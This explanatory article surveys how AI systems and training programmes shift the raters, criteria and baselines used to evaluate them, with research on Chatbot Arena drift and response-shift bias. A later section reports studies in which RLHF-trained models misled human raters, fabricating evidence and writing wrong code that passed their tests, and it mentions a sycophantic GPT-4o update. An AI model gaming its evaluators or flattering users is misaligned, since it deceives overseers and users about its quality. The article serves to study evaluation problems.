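# The evaluator problem in AI assessment: how AI systems change the people, tests and baselines used to judge them

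## What the evaluator problem is

The evaluator problem is that AI systems can change what is used to judge them, which makes them hard to judge over time. Every evaluation needs an evaluator (a person, a panel, a program or another model that gives the verdict), a means of measurement, and something to compare the system with. If the system changes one of these, its score can rise without the system getting better, or stay flat while it improves.

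Suppose a panel of readers rates essays from an AI writing tool on a ten-point scale. The essays average 6.0 in January and 7.0 in June, after several updates to the tool. The organisers also include the same human-written essay in both rounds without telling the panel, and its rating rises from 6.0 to 6.6. How much did the tool improve?

One way to answer is to treat each score as a sum:

observed score = quality of the text + leniency of the evaluator

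The change in a score is then the change in quality plus the change in leniency. The human essay's quality did not change, so its rise of 0.6 is entirely due to increased leniency. If the panel's leniency towards the tool's essays increased by the same amount, it accounts for 0.6 of their gain of 1.0, and the tool's real gain is 0.4. The unchanged essay is an anchor, an item that evaluators score again each round to reveal drift in their scoring. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) made the same subtraction in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, using a repeated research idea instead of an essay.

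The estimate depends on that "if". If the panel members spent the spring using the tool and came to like its tidy paragraphs, their leniency towards its essays might have grown by 0.9, and the real gain would be 0.1. If they instead tired of its mannerisms, their leniency might have grown by only 0.2, and the real gain would be 0.8. The four observed scores would be the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues checked a related worry and found no sign that ideas with high ratings drifted differently from ideas with low ones. But their anchor was human-written, so the check doesn't show whether ratings of human and AI ideas drift alike.

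### Why more ratings do not help

Readers also disagree with one another, and each reader's scoring varies from day to day. Averaging more ratings reduces this noise. If the errors are independent, the average of 400 ratings has a tenth of the random error of the average of 4. Averaging does not reduce leniency that all the readers share. Ten thousand readers who had been through the same spring would give a very precise estimate of the tool's gain, 1.0, that was still 0.6 too high.

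The trouble is worse when leniency depends on exposure to the system. Write Q for quality, E for how much the evaluators have used the system, and g for how much each unit of use adds to their leniency. Then

change in score = change in Q + g × change in E

None of this depends on the number of ratings. People tend to use a tool more as it gets better, so Q and E often rise over the same months. When they do, the scores alone are not enough to separate one from the other.

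Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs drew at least fifty votes in mid-2023 and at least fifty in 2024. The share rose for every pair, and their combined share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

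Even with a million votes, the share of "both are bad" votes was a misleading measure of whether models were getting better or worse. It rose significantly for seventeen of the eighteen fixed models with the most data, so anyone who tracked them one at a time would have concluded that seventeen unchanged products were getting worse. Across the whole site, the share barely changed, from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end, although models had improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023.

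The anchor did work. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Four of the eighteen models still had a significant trend in one direction or the other, so the drift was mostly common to all the models.

Choices between two answers also stayed stable during 2024, with no trend in the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner. The additive model may explain why, since a voter's leniency cancels out of the difference between two answers if it is the same for both.

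(quality of A + leniency) − (quality of B + leniency) = quality of A − quality of B

A "both are bad" vote has no such protection, because it compares the better answer with the voter's own standard. Rankings are stable, but they show only the order of the models, not whether any of them is good enough.

The evidence that the voters really changed is fairly strong. The rise remains after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and for changes to the site's interface. It also appears over time within the same network address, a proxy for the same voter, at 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were harsher even on their first recorded vote. But the log does not record which other AI systems the voters had used. The average strength of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so the data cannot separate the effect of better AI from that of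 anything else that grew over the same months. The data also end in August 2024, several generations of models ago.

Measurement drift is any change over time in how an evaluator or an instrument, such as a questionnaire or scoring guide, scores the same thing, whatever the cause. System-induced drift is measurement drift caused by the system under evaluation. Chen and colleagues demonstrated measurement drift. It is plausible to infer that AI progress caused it, but even then the cause would be AI in general more than the particular models being evaluated. An anchor shows how large a drift is but not what caused it. Finding the cause requires varying people's exposure to AI. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which some people work with stronger AI and others with weaker AI, and then all of them rate the same saved answers.

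### Instrumentation

The evaluator problem is an instance of a general hazard that experimental psychologists called instrumentation long before language models existed. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) defines instrumentation as a change in the calibration of a measuring instrument, or in the observers or scorers, that produces a change in the measurements. It is one of the book's eight threats to internal validity, the question of whether the treatment made any difference in the experiment at hand. For example, a spring scale can stretch with use, and graders can shift their standards between one batch of essays and the next.

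Campbell and Stanley suggest shuffling the old and new essays together and having graders mark them without knowing which came first. In the invented case, the panel would reread the tool's January essays in June, mixed in with the new ones, and apply a single standard to both. The January essays are a better anchor than one human essay because they come from the same source as the new ones. But if the panel has acquired a taste for the tool's latest style in particular, the new essays will still benefit from it in the shuffled pile.

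Campbell and Stanley had in mind "autonomous changes" in the instrument, which go on whatever the treatment does. A randomly assigned control group deals with those, because both groups' scores drift by the same amount and the comparison removes it. System-induced drift breaks the symmetry. Let D be the drift that affects everyone and T the extra drift that the treatment causes in the people who receive it and then do the rating. If only the treated group's real quality changes, the subtraction runs:

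(change in quality + D + T) − D = change in quality + T

The control group removes D but not T. Howard (1980) made this point in *Response-Shift Bias* about people who rate themselves before and after an intervention: if the intervention changes the standard they use (a response shift), even a true experiment can give an invalid result.

Campbell and Stanley also advise using the same observers for both groups and not telling them who received the treatment. This partly solves the problem when the observers haven't been exposed to the treatment themselves. That is hard to arrange with AI, since many of the people best qualified to judge a writing tool already use one.

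### Noise, Goodhart's law and behaviour under test

Three other problems can make scores misleading even when the evaluator hasn't changed. The first is ordinary noise, which doesn't consistently raise or lower scores. The anchor essay gets 6.2 one month and 5.9 the next, and averaging over more readers corrects this.

Goodhart's law is the related idea that people most easily confuse with the evaluator problem. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control, as quoted in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is often attributed to Goodhart, but *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's open scholarship glossary, credits the anthropologist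 Marilyn Strathern, who published it in 1997.

In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) apply the law to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A developer who knows the tasks does best by maximising performance on exactly those, and has no incentive from the score to improve at anything else. Their example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose scores jumped after its first release. They say the companies had learned which indicators counted but had not become more transparent in general.

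They also describe four ways the law operates. The top scorer on an imperfect test is partly lucky. A test that ranks typical models well may fail on an extreme one. A safety test may work only because careful training produces both a passing score and a safe model, so it stops working if a developer finds a way to pass without that training. And a developer may deliberately exploit the gap between score and quality.

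None of the four requires the scoring to change. If an evaluator marks a January submission again in June, Goodhart's law predicts the same score, apart from noise. In the invented case, the June score is different. The two problems can occur together, as when a developer trains a tool on a panel's ratings and the panel's taste then shifts towards what the tool produces.

A system that behaves differently when someone is testing it also leaves the evaluator unchanged. The evaluator correctly scores what the system did, but the result doesn't carry over to ordinary use. People also behave differently when they are tested. Campbell and Stanley mention a study of weight control in which the first weigh-in may itself prompt people to lose weight, and they list such effects under "testing", separately from instrumentation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025)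 gives a medical example in which staff in a trial of a diagnostic tool might attend to its recommendations more closely than they would in routine practice.

### What a system can change

In the invented case, the AI system affected only the readers' standard. AI systems can also affect other parts of an evaluation. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) says that measurement is part of the loops it describes.

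- The rater's standard is how good a text has to be to earn a 7. Readers who meet better machine prose every month may mark the same page lower, as Arena's voters seem to have done. Readers who grow fond of it may mark it higher.
- The criteria are the qualities that count at all. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that developers revised their grading criteria as they read a model's outputs, and calls this criteria drift. Any change to the model can set it off again. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar revisions, but asks how much of this is a real change of criteria and how much a reaction to the particular outputs in front of people.
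- The baseline is the performance that serves for comparison, usually that of people working without the system. If writers lose the habit of drafting alone, the tool's advantage over unaided writers grows while the tool stands still.
- The outcome record is the data on what actually happened, against which evaluators check predictions. A warning that leads a nurse to act may prevent the event it predicted, and then it looks like a false alarm. Even without such effects the record depends on who keeps it. Somebody chooses which events to log and how to define them, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the developer or operator of a deployed system often holds the most complete data.
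- The test items can depend on the systems they test. If the makers of a benchmark keep only the questions that current models get wrong, those models' weaknesses decide what is in the exam.
- The automated judge may be a judge model, a language model that scores the output of AI systems. When the judge and the system come from the same family, one change in training can move both.

Grading the same essay again would reveal a shift in the standard, and often in the criteria or the judge model. But it would not detect changes in a baseline or an outcome record, where the people or events behind the comparison can change while the ratings stay steady.

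## Training programmes that changed how people rated themselves

Psychologists ran into the evaluator problem in the 1970s, in training courses where the trainees judged their own progress. George Howard and colleagues were evaluating an Air Force course in communication skills that aimed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated their dogmatism before and after, and the ratings went up. Either the course had backfired or the ratings were misleading. In interviews, participants said the course had done them good, but it had also led them to believe they had been more dogmatic at the start than they had realised.

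Howard's group concluded that the course had changed the standard people used to judge dogmatism, and called this a response shift. They published the puzzling result in 1979 with four follow-up studies. *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) summarises all five studies.

### The arithmetic of a response shift

Suppose a trainee rates their own listening skill at 7 out of 10 before a course and at 6 after it. The trainee then says that by today's standard the earlier self was a 3. The before-and-after change is 6 − 7 = −1, but the retrospective change is 6 − 3 = +3. The equation for the panel of essay readers also fits this case:

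change in rating = change in skill + change in leniency

−1 = 3 + (−4)

The trainee improved by 3 points and also began to judge themselves 4 points more harshly. They had first rated themselves 7, but in hindsight they rated that same earlier self 3.

The trainee's earlier self serves as an anchor because the trainee rates it twice. A panel can reread an old essay, but the trainee has to rate their earlier self from memory. If the course made the trainee judge their earlier self too harshly, and that self deserved a 5 by the new standard, the gain was 1, not 3.

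### Why random assignment does not help

Now add an untrained person who started out the same.

| | Rating before | Rating after | Earlier self, rated afterwards | Before-and-after change | Retrospective change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 7 | 6 | 3 | −1 | +3 |
| Untrained | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Only the trained person's standard has shifted, so an experimenter who compares how much each person's self-rating changed finds −1 for the trained person and 0 for the other, and concludes that the course did slight harm.

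Comparing only the final ratings also makes the course look harmful, because afterwards the trained person gives a 6 and the untrained person gives a 7. Howard therefore applied the warning to all three of Campbell and Stanley's true experimental designs, including the one with no pretest.

A treatment can bias the comparison between treated and control groups without raising anyone's standards. Aiken and West (1990), in *Invalidity of True Experiments*, list several biases that distort everyone's self-ratings at the start and that treatment then reduces. People may not understand the quality they are rating, may need to explain away severe distress, or may be too drugged or distressed to report accurately. They may also present themselves in whatever way will get them the treatment. By the end of the trial, the treated group no longer has that motive, but the control group may still have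 it.

### The then-test

Howard's group proposed a remedy called the retrospective pretest, or "then-test". After the course, people rate themselves as they are now and then as they were before it. The researchers presumed that people would use the same standard for both ratings because they give both from the same point of view. The gain is the posttest minus the then-test. Any gap between the then-test and the original pretest is evidence of a response shift.

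Researchers had asked for ratings in hindsight since the early 1950s, mostly because they had no pretest. Howard's group gave a pretest and used hindsight ratings to check it.

They began by repeating the Air Force evaluation with two groups of participants. One group gave ordinary ratings before and after the course and reported no change in dogmatism. The other gave a posttest and a then-test, and 71% of them reported becoming less dogmatic. The two groups' posttest scores did not differ significantly, so the difference came from how they rated their starting point. The then-test results also agreed with what participants wrote about the course.

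This shows that the two methods give different results, but not which result is right. The next study therefore included a measure that did not depend on self-rating. The researchers randomly assigned women who scored as "highly feminine" on a sex-role questionnaire to a control group or to sessions that taught skills stereotyped as masculine, such as assertiveness. The women rated themselves and also responded aloud to eight taped situations before and after the sessions, and the researchers coded their responses.

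Then-test ratings differed significantly from pretest ratings among the women who attended the sessions but not in the control group, as would be expected if the sessions caused the shift. The two groups differed significantly in 4 of 12 analyses using ordinary change scores and in 8 of 12 using then-test change scores. The extra significant results are weak evidence on their own, since a method that exaggerated every gain would also produce them. Changes in the coded responses provide stronger evidence, because they correlated more highly with the then-test gains than with the ordinary ones. A year later, the women's retrospective ratings were still closer to their first then-test than to their original pretest on most scales.

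A fourth study repeated the main result with further measures of assertiveness and sex roles. The fifth followed students through a semester-long course in helping skills. Each student held a half-hour interview with a volunteer client before and after the course, and judges rated the interviews. The judges' ratings and the then-test gains both showed significant improvement, but the ordinary self-ratings showed no overall effect.

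On this evidence, the then-test was the better measure for these courses. However, Nimon and Allen give no sample sizes for the five studies. They also repeat a caution from Howard's group about the correlations, which is that change scores can be unreliable because each is the difference between two noisy numbers.

### Can people judge their earlier selves?

The then-test's obvious weakness is that it relies on memory. Howard's group tested students' memory in the helping-skills study by also asking them to recall the ratings they had given at the start. On average the students recalled them almost exactly, and the recalled ratings differed significantly from the then-test ratings. The students remembered their old answers but no longer agreed with them.

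Nakonezny and Rodgers (2005), in *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest*, ran a similar check on 240 students at a Texas university. Of these, 124 were taking a course that included lectures on infectious disease epidemiology, and 116 were taking a different health course without them. Students rated their knowledge of the subject from 0 to 5, and about four months later those who had taken this pretest tried to recall their rating. The epidemiology students recalled an average of 1.22, not significantly different from the actual 1.05, and the comparison group's average was almost exactly right. Individual students were less accurate. The correlation between recalled and actual ratings was only about 0.6 in both groups, so many students must have recalled a rating that was too high or too low.

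These checks answer part of the objection by showing that people can roughly remember their earlier ratings, so a changed rating isn't just the result of forgetting the old one. But someone can remember their old rating perfectly and still misjudge how skilled they were at the time.

Trainees' wish to report progress is harder to rule out. A trainee who has given up a week for a course, or who likes the trainer, can make the course look good by rating their earlier self too low. They might do this sincerely, reasoning that courses help, so they must have been worse before they took one.

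In the Texas study, the epidemiology students rated their earlier knowledge 0.16 points lower in hindsight than they had at the time, a difference that was only marginally significant. The comparison students, who had heard none of the lectures, lowered their ratings by 0.30, which was clearly significant. Nakonezny and Rodgers suggest that the comparison students wanted to give the experimenters a good result because they were earning bonus points for taking part. They still count the 0.16 drop as moderate evidence of a response shift, which is hard to accept when students who had no treatment lowered their ratings by nearly twice as much.

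The same study compared self-ratings with a ten-question knowledge test. Among the epidemiology students, gains on the knowledge test correlated at 0.32 with then-test gains and at 0.26 with gains in ordinary self-ratings. The difference favours the then-test, but it is very small and only about thirty of these students had taken both the self-rating and the knowledge test at the start, so it could easily be chance. In the comparison group, the correlation was lower for the then-test (0.04) than for ordinary self-ratings (0.27), and neither was significant.

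The weaker result may be partly because the students were rating their knowledge, on a scale with a verbal label at every point. Nakonezny and Rodgers cite earlier work in which response shifts were smaller under those conditions. The epidemiology students' ordinary ratings rose by about 1.2 points over the semester, so a shift of 0.16 would have hidden little of that gain.

The layout of the questionnaire may also have mattered. The Texas students filled in the then-test with their posttest answers in front of them. This makes it easier to apply one standard to both, but also makes it obvious which answers would count as progress.

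Even taking a pretest can affect later ratings. Sprangers and Hoogstraten (1989), in *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs*, studied 37 hospital employees in communication training and found that the pretest had a clear effect on both the posttest and the then-test. Nakonezny and Rodgers randomly assigned students to take or skip the pretests and found little sign of such an effect.

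Some evaluators have replaced the ordinary pretest with the then-test, which saves a round of data collection. Hill and Betz (2005) argue in *Revisiting the Retrospective Pretest* that this does not remove bias. They compared both kinds of rating for one programme and found that the ordinary ratings gave effects about as large as those in published trials of that programme. This is some evidence that the ordinary pretest was not hiding a large benefit, though it would be weaker evidence if the trials had also relied on ordinary self-ratings. Hill and Betz recommend ordinary pretests for measuring a programme's effects, and then-tests for learning how participants experienced the change. In a later commentary, *Back to the future*, Hill again disputes that then-tests are necessarily superior, and says that research on response shift needs a theoretical framework.

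The dispute is partly about what the gap between pretest and then-test means. Howard's group read it as a correction that people make once they know more. Critics see at least some of it as a new bias. A control group that also takes the then-test helps to decide between these readings, because its members have had no training that could correct their standards. The control group in the sex-role study showed no significant shift, which supports Howard's reading, but the comparison group in Texas showed a large one, which supports the critics.

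### Three kinds of response shift

A harsher standard is only one way the meaning of a self-rating can change. In 1976 Golembiewski and colleagues, who studied change in organisations, had already distinguished "beta change", in which people recalibrate the scale, from "gamma change", in which they come to think differently about what they are rating. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Howard's group developed its idea independently. The group's definition covered only changes in internal standards.

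Sprangers and Schwartz later combined the two lines of work and added a change in values. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting concept, response shift, as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation that comes from recalibration, reprioritisation or reconceptualisation.

Recalibration is a change in the person's internal standard, as in the Air Force course. It can exaggerate a benefit as well as hide one. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* illustrates this with a patient named Bill, who rates his pain at 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, Bill thinks the 8 should have been a 6, which reduces his apparent improvement from 3 points to 1.

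Reprioritisation is a change in how much weight a person gives each part of the quality being rated. Suppose a trainee scores 8 for speaking and 4 for listening, and at first gives speaking three quarters of the weight. The overall rating is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. If the course persuades the trainee to give listening three quarters of the weight instead, the rating falls to 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5, although neither skill has changed.

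Reconceptualisation is a change in what the person takes the quality being rated to be. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* gives the example of patients with depression, who may start to count bodily symptoms as part of it only after treatment.

According to Sébille and colleagues, the then-test aims to detect only recalibration. Reconceptualisation is a particular problem for it, because the original pretest and the then-test may then rate different things, in which case the difference between the scores isn't a meaningful quantity. Nimon and Allen report a similar argument by Craig and colleagues (2000) that, after a response shift, the size of the gap between the then-test and the pretest is as hard to interpret as the ordinary change score.

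### Looking for a shift without relying on memory

If a questionnaire has several questions about the same quality, researchers can look for a response shift without asking anyone to remember anything. They use a statistical model of how each answer depends on the quality behind it:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying level + error

The intercept sets how high people tend to score on that question at a given underlying level, and the loading is how strongly the answer changes with that level. Researchers fit the model to answers from before and after the programme and check whether the same intercepts and loadings hold for both. If they do, the questionnaire has measurement invariance, meaning that equal answers stand for equal levels at both times. A changed intercept suggests recalibration, a changed loading suggests reprioritisation, and a question that starts or stops being related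 to the quality at all suggests reconceptualisation.

A survey might ask pupils five questions about how often other pupils bully them. After an anti-bullying programme, their answers to four questions fall by half a point, but their answers to the fifth, about being left out, rise by half a point. Pupils may now count more things as being left out. The model can detect this kind of shift only by comparing the affected questions with others that pupils still interpret the same way. If the programme made pupils count more incidents under all five questions equally, the model would treat the result as a real increase in bullying. A then-test could still reveal that shift, so each method partly makes up for the other's limitations.

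Shaw, Cross and Zubrick (2016), in *Testing for Response Shift Bias in Evaluations of School Antibullying Programs*, studied 3,382 Grade 8 pupils in 35 schools in the Cyber Friendly Schools Project, a trial that randomly assigned whole schools. They had good reason to expect response shift, since a programme that teaches children to recognise bullying might well lead them to report more of it. They compared ordinary and retrospective pretests of bullying involvement, and tested the invariance of the bullying questionnaire over time. They found no evidence of any of the three kinds of response shift.

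The results may differ from those of the Air Force course because pupils reported how often they had been involved in bullying, which depends less on a personal standard than rating one's own dogmatism does. The study was also large, and the results of two methods with different weaknesses agreed.

Shaw and colleagues still advise evaluators of other programmes to test for response shift, and the then-test's mixed record supports this advice. A gap between the pretest and the then-test, which both rate the same earlier self, does not prove a response shift. According to Sébille and colleagues, a mismatch between the change in scores and the change in the quality itself is necessary for a response shift but not sufficient, because something else may have caused it. They examined eleven methods and found none that was best for every purpose. Dropping the ordinary pretest is therefore risky.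 If Shaw and colleagues had assumed that the programme would change the pupils' standards and collected only then-tests, they would have had no original answers for comparison and could not have found out that the standards had stayed the same.

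## Scientists and other human raters of AI output

Scientists who rate other people's research ideas have less of a stake in the result than trainees who rate themselves, but their ratings are not very stable either.

Zhang, Wang and Chen studied 63 researchers at Duke University: 21 faculty members and 42 postdocs, graduate students or research staff. Each researcher completed two surveys. Each survey contained seven short research ideas in random order, six from an AI system and one from a recent published paper close to the researcher's field. The AI system chose its six ideas afresh for the second survey, but the published idea stayed the same to serve as an anchor. The researchers rated every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10, producing 7,938 ratings in all.

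### The same idea, rated twice

The repeated idea's average overall score rose by 0.44 points between the surveys. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01 (P = 0.121), so the rise could easily be due to chance. The first version of the paper reported a significant rise of 0.61 points. In the second version, Zhang and colleagues ran the analysis eight times with different rules for removing outliers. The estimates ranged from 0.31 to 0.48, and only one was significant. It is therefore unclear whether the researchers as a group became more lenient.

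It is much clearer that individual researchers were inconsistent. Test-retest reliability measures how closely people's second scores match their first, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the repeated idea it was about 0.59, and it stayed between 0.59 and 0.74 whichever outliers Zhang and colleagues removed. The typical error in a single score was about 1.6 points. Two scores from the same researcher for the same idea would have to differ by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the difference clearly exceeded the noise.

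The researchers seem to have changed how generously they scored more than which qualities they valued. Applicability and clarity predicted the overall score most strongly, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in the weight of any quality between the surveys.

Other people who rate AI output are inconsistent too. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received ratings across the entire scale, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). The paper suggests that people often have no real preference about a routine factual answer or a greeting, so they make up a rating on the spot. It recommends asking people to rate the same items again to find out which ratings are stable. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on training from human feedback, most of which did not even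 give figures for how well their raters agreed with one another.

### Tuning an AI system to one round of ratings

Zhang and colleagues also used the first survey to improve their AI system and the second to test whether it had improved. In this system, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 100 ideas for each participant by combining a recent paper in the participant's area with a highly cited paper from the same department or a different one. A language-model evaluator then scored these ideas on the same eight qualities that the researchers used, and the system picked six.

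For the first survey, Zhang and colleagues set the weights of the eight qualities by hand. Originality and departure from existing approaches each counted for a quarter of the total, and clarity for a twentieth. After the survey, they adjusted the evaluator's score on each quality to match the human ratings, then estimated which weights best predicted the researchers' overall scores. On ideas held back from the fitting, the prediction error was 1.86, compared with 15.35 for a version that weighted all the qualities equally. The system used the new weights to pick six ideas for the second survey.

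The AI ideas in the second survey scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first, but the repeated idea gained 0.44. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each researcher's change on the repeated idea from the same researcher's change on the AI ideas. The average difference was −0.16 points (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). When they left out the AI ideas that the system had picked both times, the raw gain rose to 0.57, but the corrected gain was only 0.12 and not significant.

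Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning to a single round of ratings produced only a transient gain, but the study may have been too small to tell. Each researcher rated only one anchor, and single ratings are noisy, so the anchor's average change has a standard error of about 0.28 points, roughly as large as the gain it was supposed to correct. The corrected result is compatible with a real improvement of almost half a point or with the ideas having got worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more anchors per person would help, but the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes.

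The choice of raters may also have hidden an improvement. The tuning used ratings from the 41 faculty members who answered the first survey. Only 21 of them answered the second, and the other 42 people who judged the tuned system were not faculty. If junior researchers have different tastes from their supervisors, they would give a system less credit for having learned the supervisors' tastes.

The study does not show that exposure to AI caused any of the drift, because everyone saw AI ideas in both surveys. The order of the ideas, the quality of the ideas before the repeated one, the time of day, the gap between surveys and the researcher's seniority did not explain the changes. Zhang and colleagues do not settle what did. Researchers' fields may have moved on in the meantime, or the researchers may have judged the repeated idea by contrast with what they had seen in the first survey.

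### Training a model on human approval

The evidence about how AI systems affect raters is more direct when developers train the systems to get good ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The language model can raise its score by giving answers that are better or that only look better to the raters.

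Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes people worse at spotting a model's errors. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve a coding problem, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

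For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers to the same kind of question and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because their raters also relied mostly on simple tests.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
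|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. The raters were making an effort, since the readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests even when it was wrong.

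The same people judged both versions, but the kind of mistake they saw changed. Their standards did not necessarily change. Wen and colleagues describe the result as a consequence of Goodhart's law. It also matters for the evaluator problem, because it means that a panel's error rate depends on the model being judged as well as on the panel. A developer who measures how accurate raters are on one model's outputs cannot assume that they will be as accurate on the next model's.

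### How much of that result survives

The reading results have since come under serious criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the training had cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), to about 480. By their estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. Such training cannot teach a model to answer correctly, though it can still teach it to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

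They then repeated the training for the general reward model with the full passages, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result seems to depend on more than one feature of the setup.

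Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that shortening inputs is common outside the richest laboratories, and that they withheld the passage to imitate raters without time to check a long document. The second point reasonably describes hurried raters. But their paper presented the setup as standard practice and mentioned neither the shortened inputs nor the withheld passage. Chandna and colleagues are right that these choices make the result much less informative about ordinary RLHF.

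In their critique, Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. In the programming task, the training shortened only about a third of the problems, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the strongest of the three, but it came from only ten raters, and the increase in their error rates was barely significant (P = 0.049).

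The remaining evidence is fairly good that people can become much less accurate when a model makes errors they don't usually catch, but weak on how often normal training produces such a model. The two models were also small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

Later work supports the general worry but doesn't settle how large the effect is. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%, while misleading language also became more common. In a test of political neutrality, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. These figures measure what the model wrote, not whether raters noticed. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius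 Loops?* (2026) recounts. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that flattering AI responses increased people's trust in the model and preference for it, while making them less willing to repair conflicts with other people. A satisfaction score would credit the model for the added trust and preference without measuring the reduced willingness to repair conflicts.

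### Does using AI change people's judgment?

Some experiments have varied people's exposure to AI directly. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot ran several such experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main one, people saw a set of twelve faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. Glickman and Sharot had trained an AI on slightly biased human answers, and it exaggerated the bias and called about 65% of the sets more sad.

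Participants first did the task alone and called 49.9% of the sets "more sad". Then, in each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could change their mind afterwards. Their first answers drifted towards the AI's bias, averaging 56.3% "more sad" over these trials and reaching 61.4% in the last block. The average shift was large, at 0.84 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Participants whose partners were other people showed no such increase.

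This matters for any evaluation in which raters see an AI's verdict alongside the work. Asking participants to answer first did not protect them from the AI's influence here, because they had learned from earlier trials. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgments, but even this improvement makes their earlier and later ratings hard to compare.

Writing with AI can also change people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side as people who wrote without an assistant. In a survey afterwards,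 they were also more likely to hold that view.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in *Science Advances* in March 2026 with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes moved towards the position of an assistant that offered biased autocomplete suggestions, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most people did not notice the bias or the change in their own views, and warnings made no meaningful difference. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also had more effect than ready-made arguments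 for the same position.

Half a point is a lot in an evaluation where systems often differ by less. A rater who has spent months with an assistant and absorbed some of its views may well find its answers more balanced or more accurate. Asking the rater would not help much, since the people in these experiments were mostly unaware of the influence. However, the assistants were deliberately biased, and the questions were about subjects such as the death penalty. The experiments did not test whether standards for good writing or good research change as easily as opinions on such subjects.

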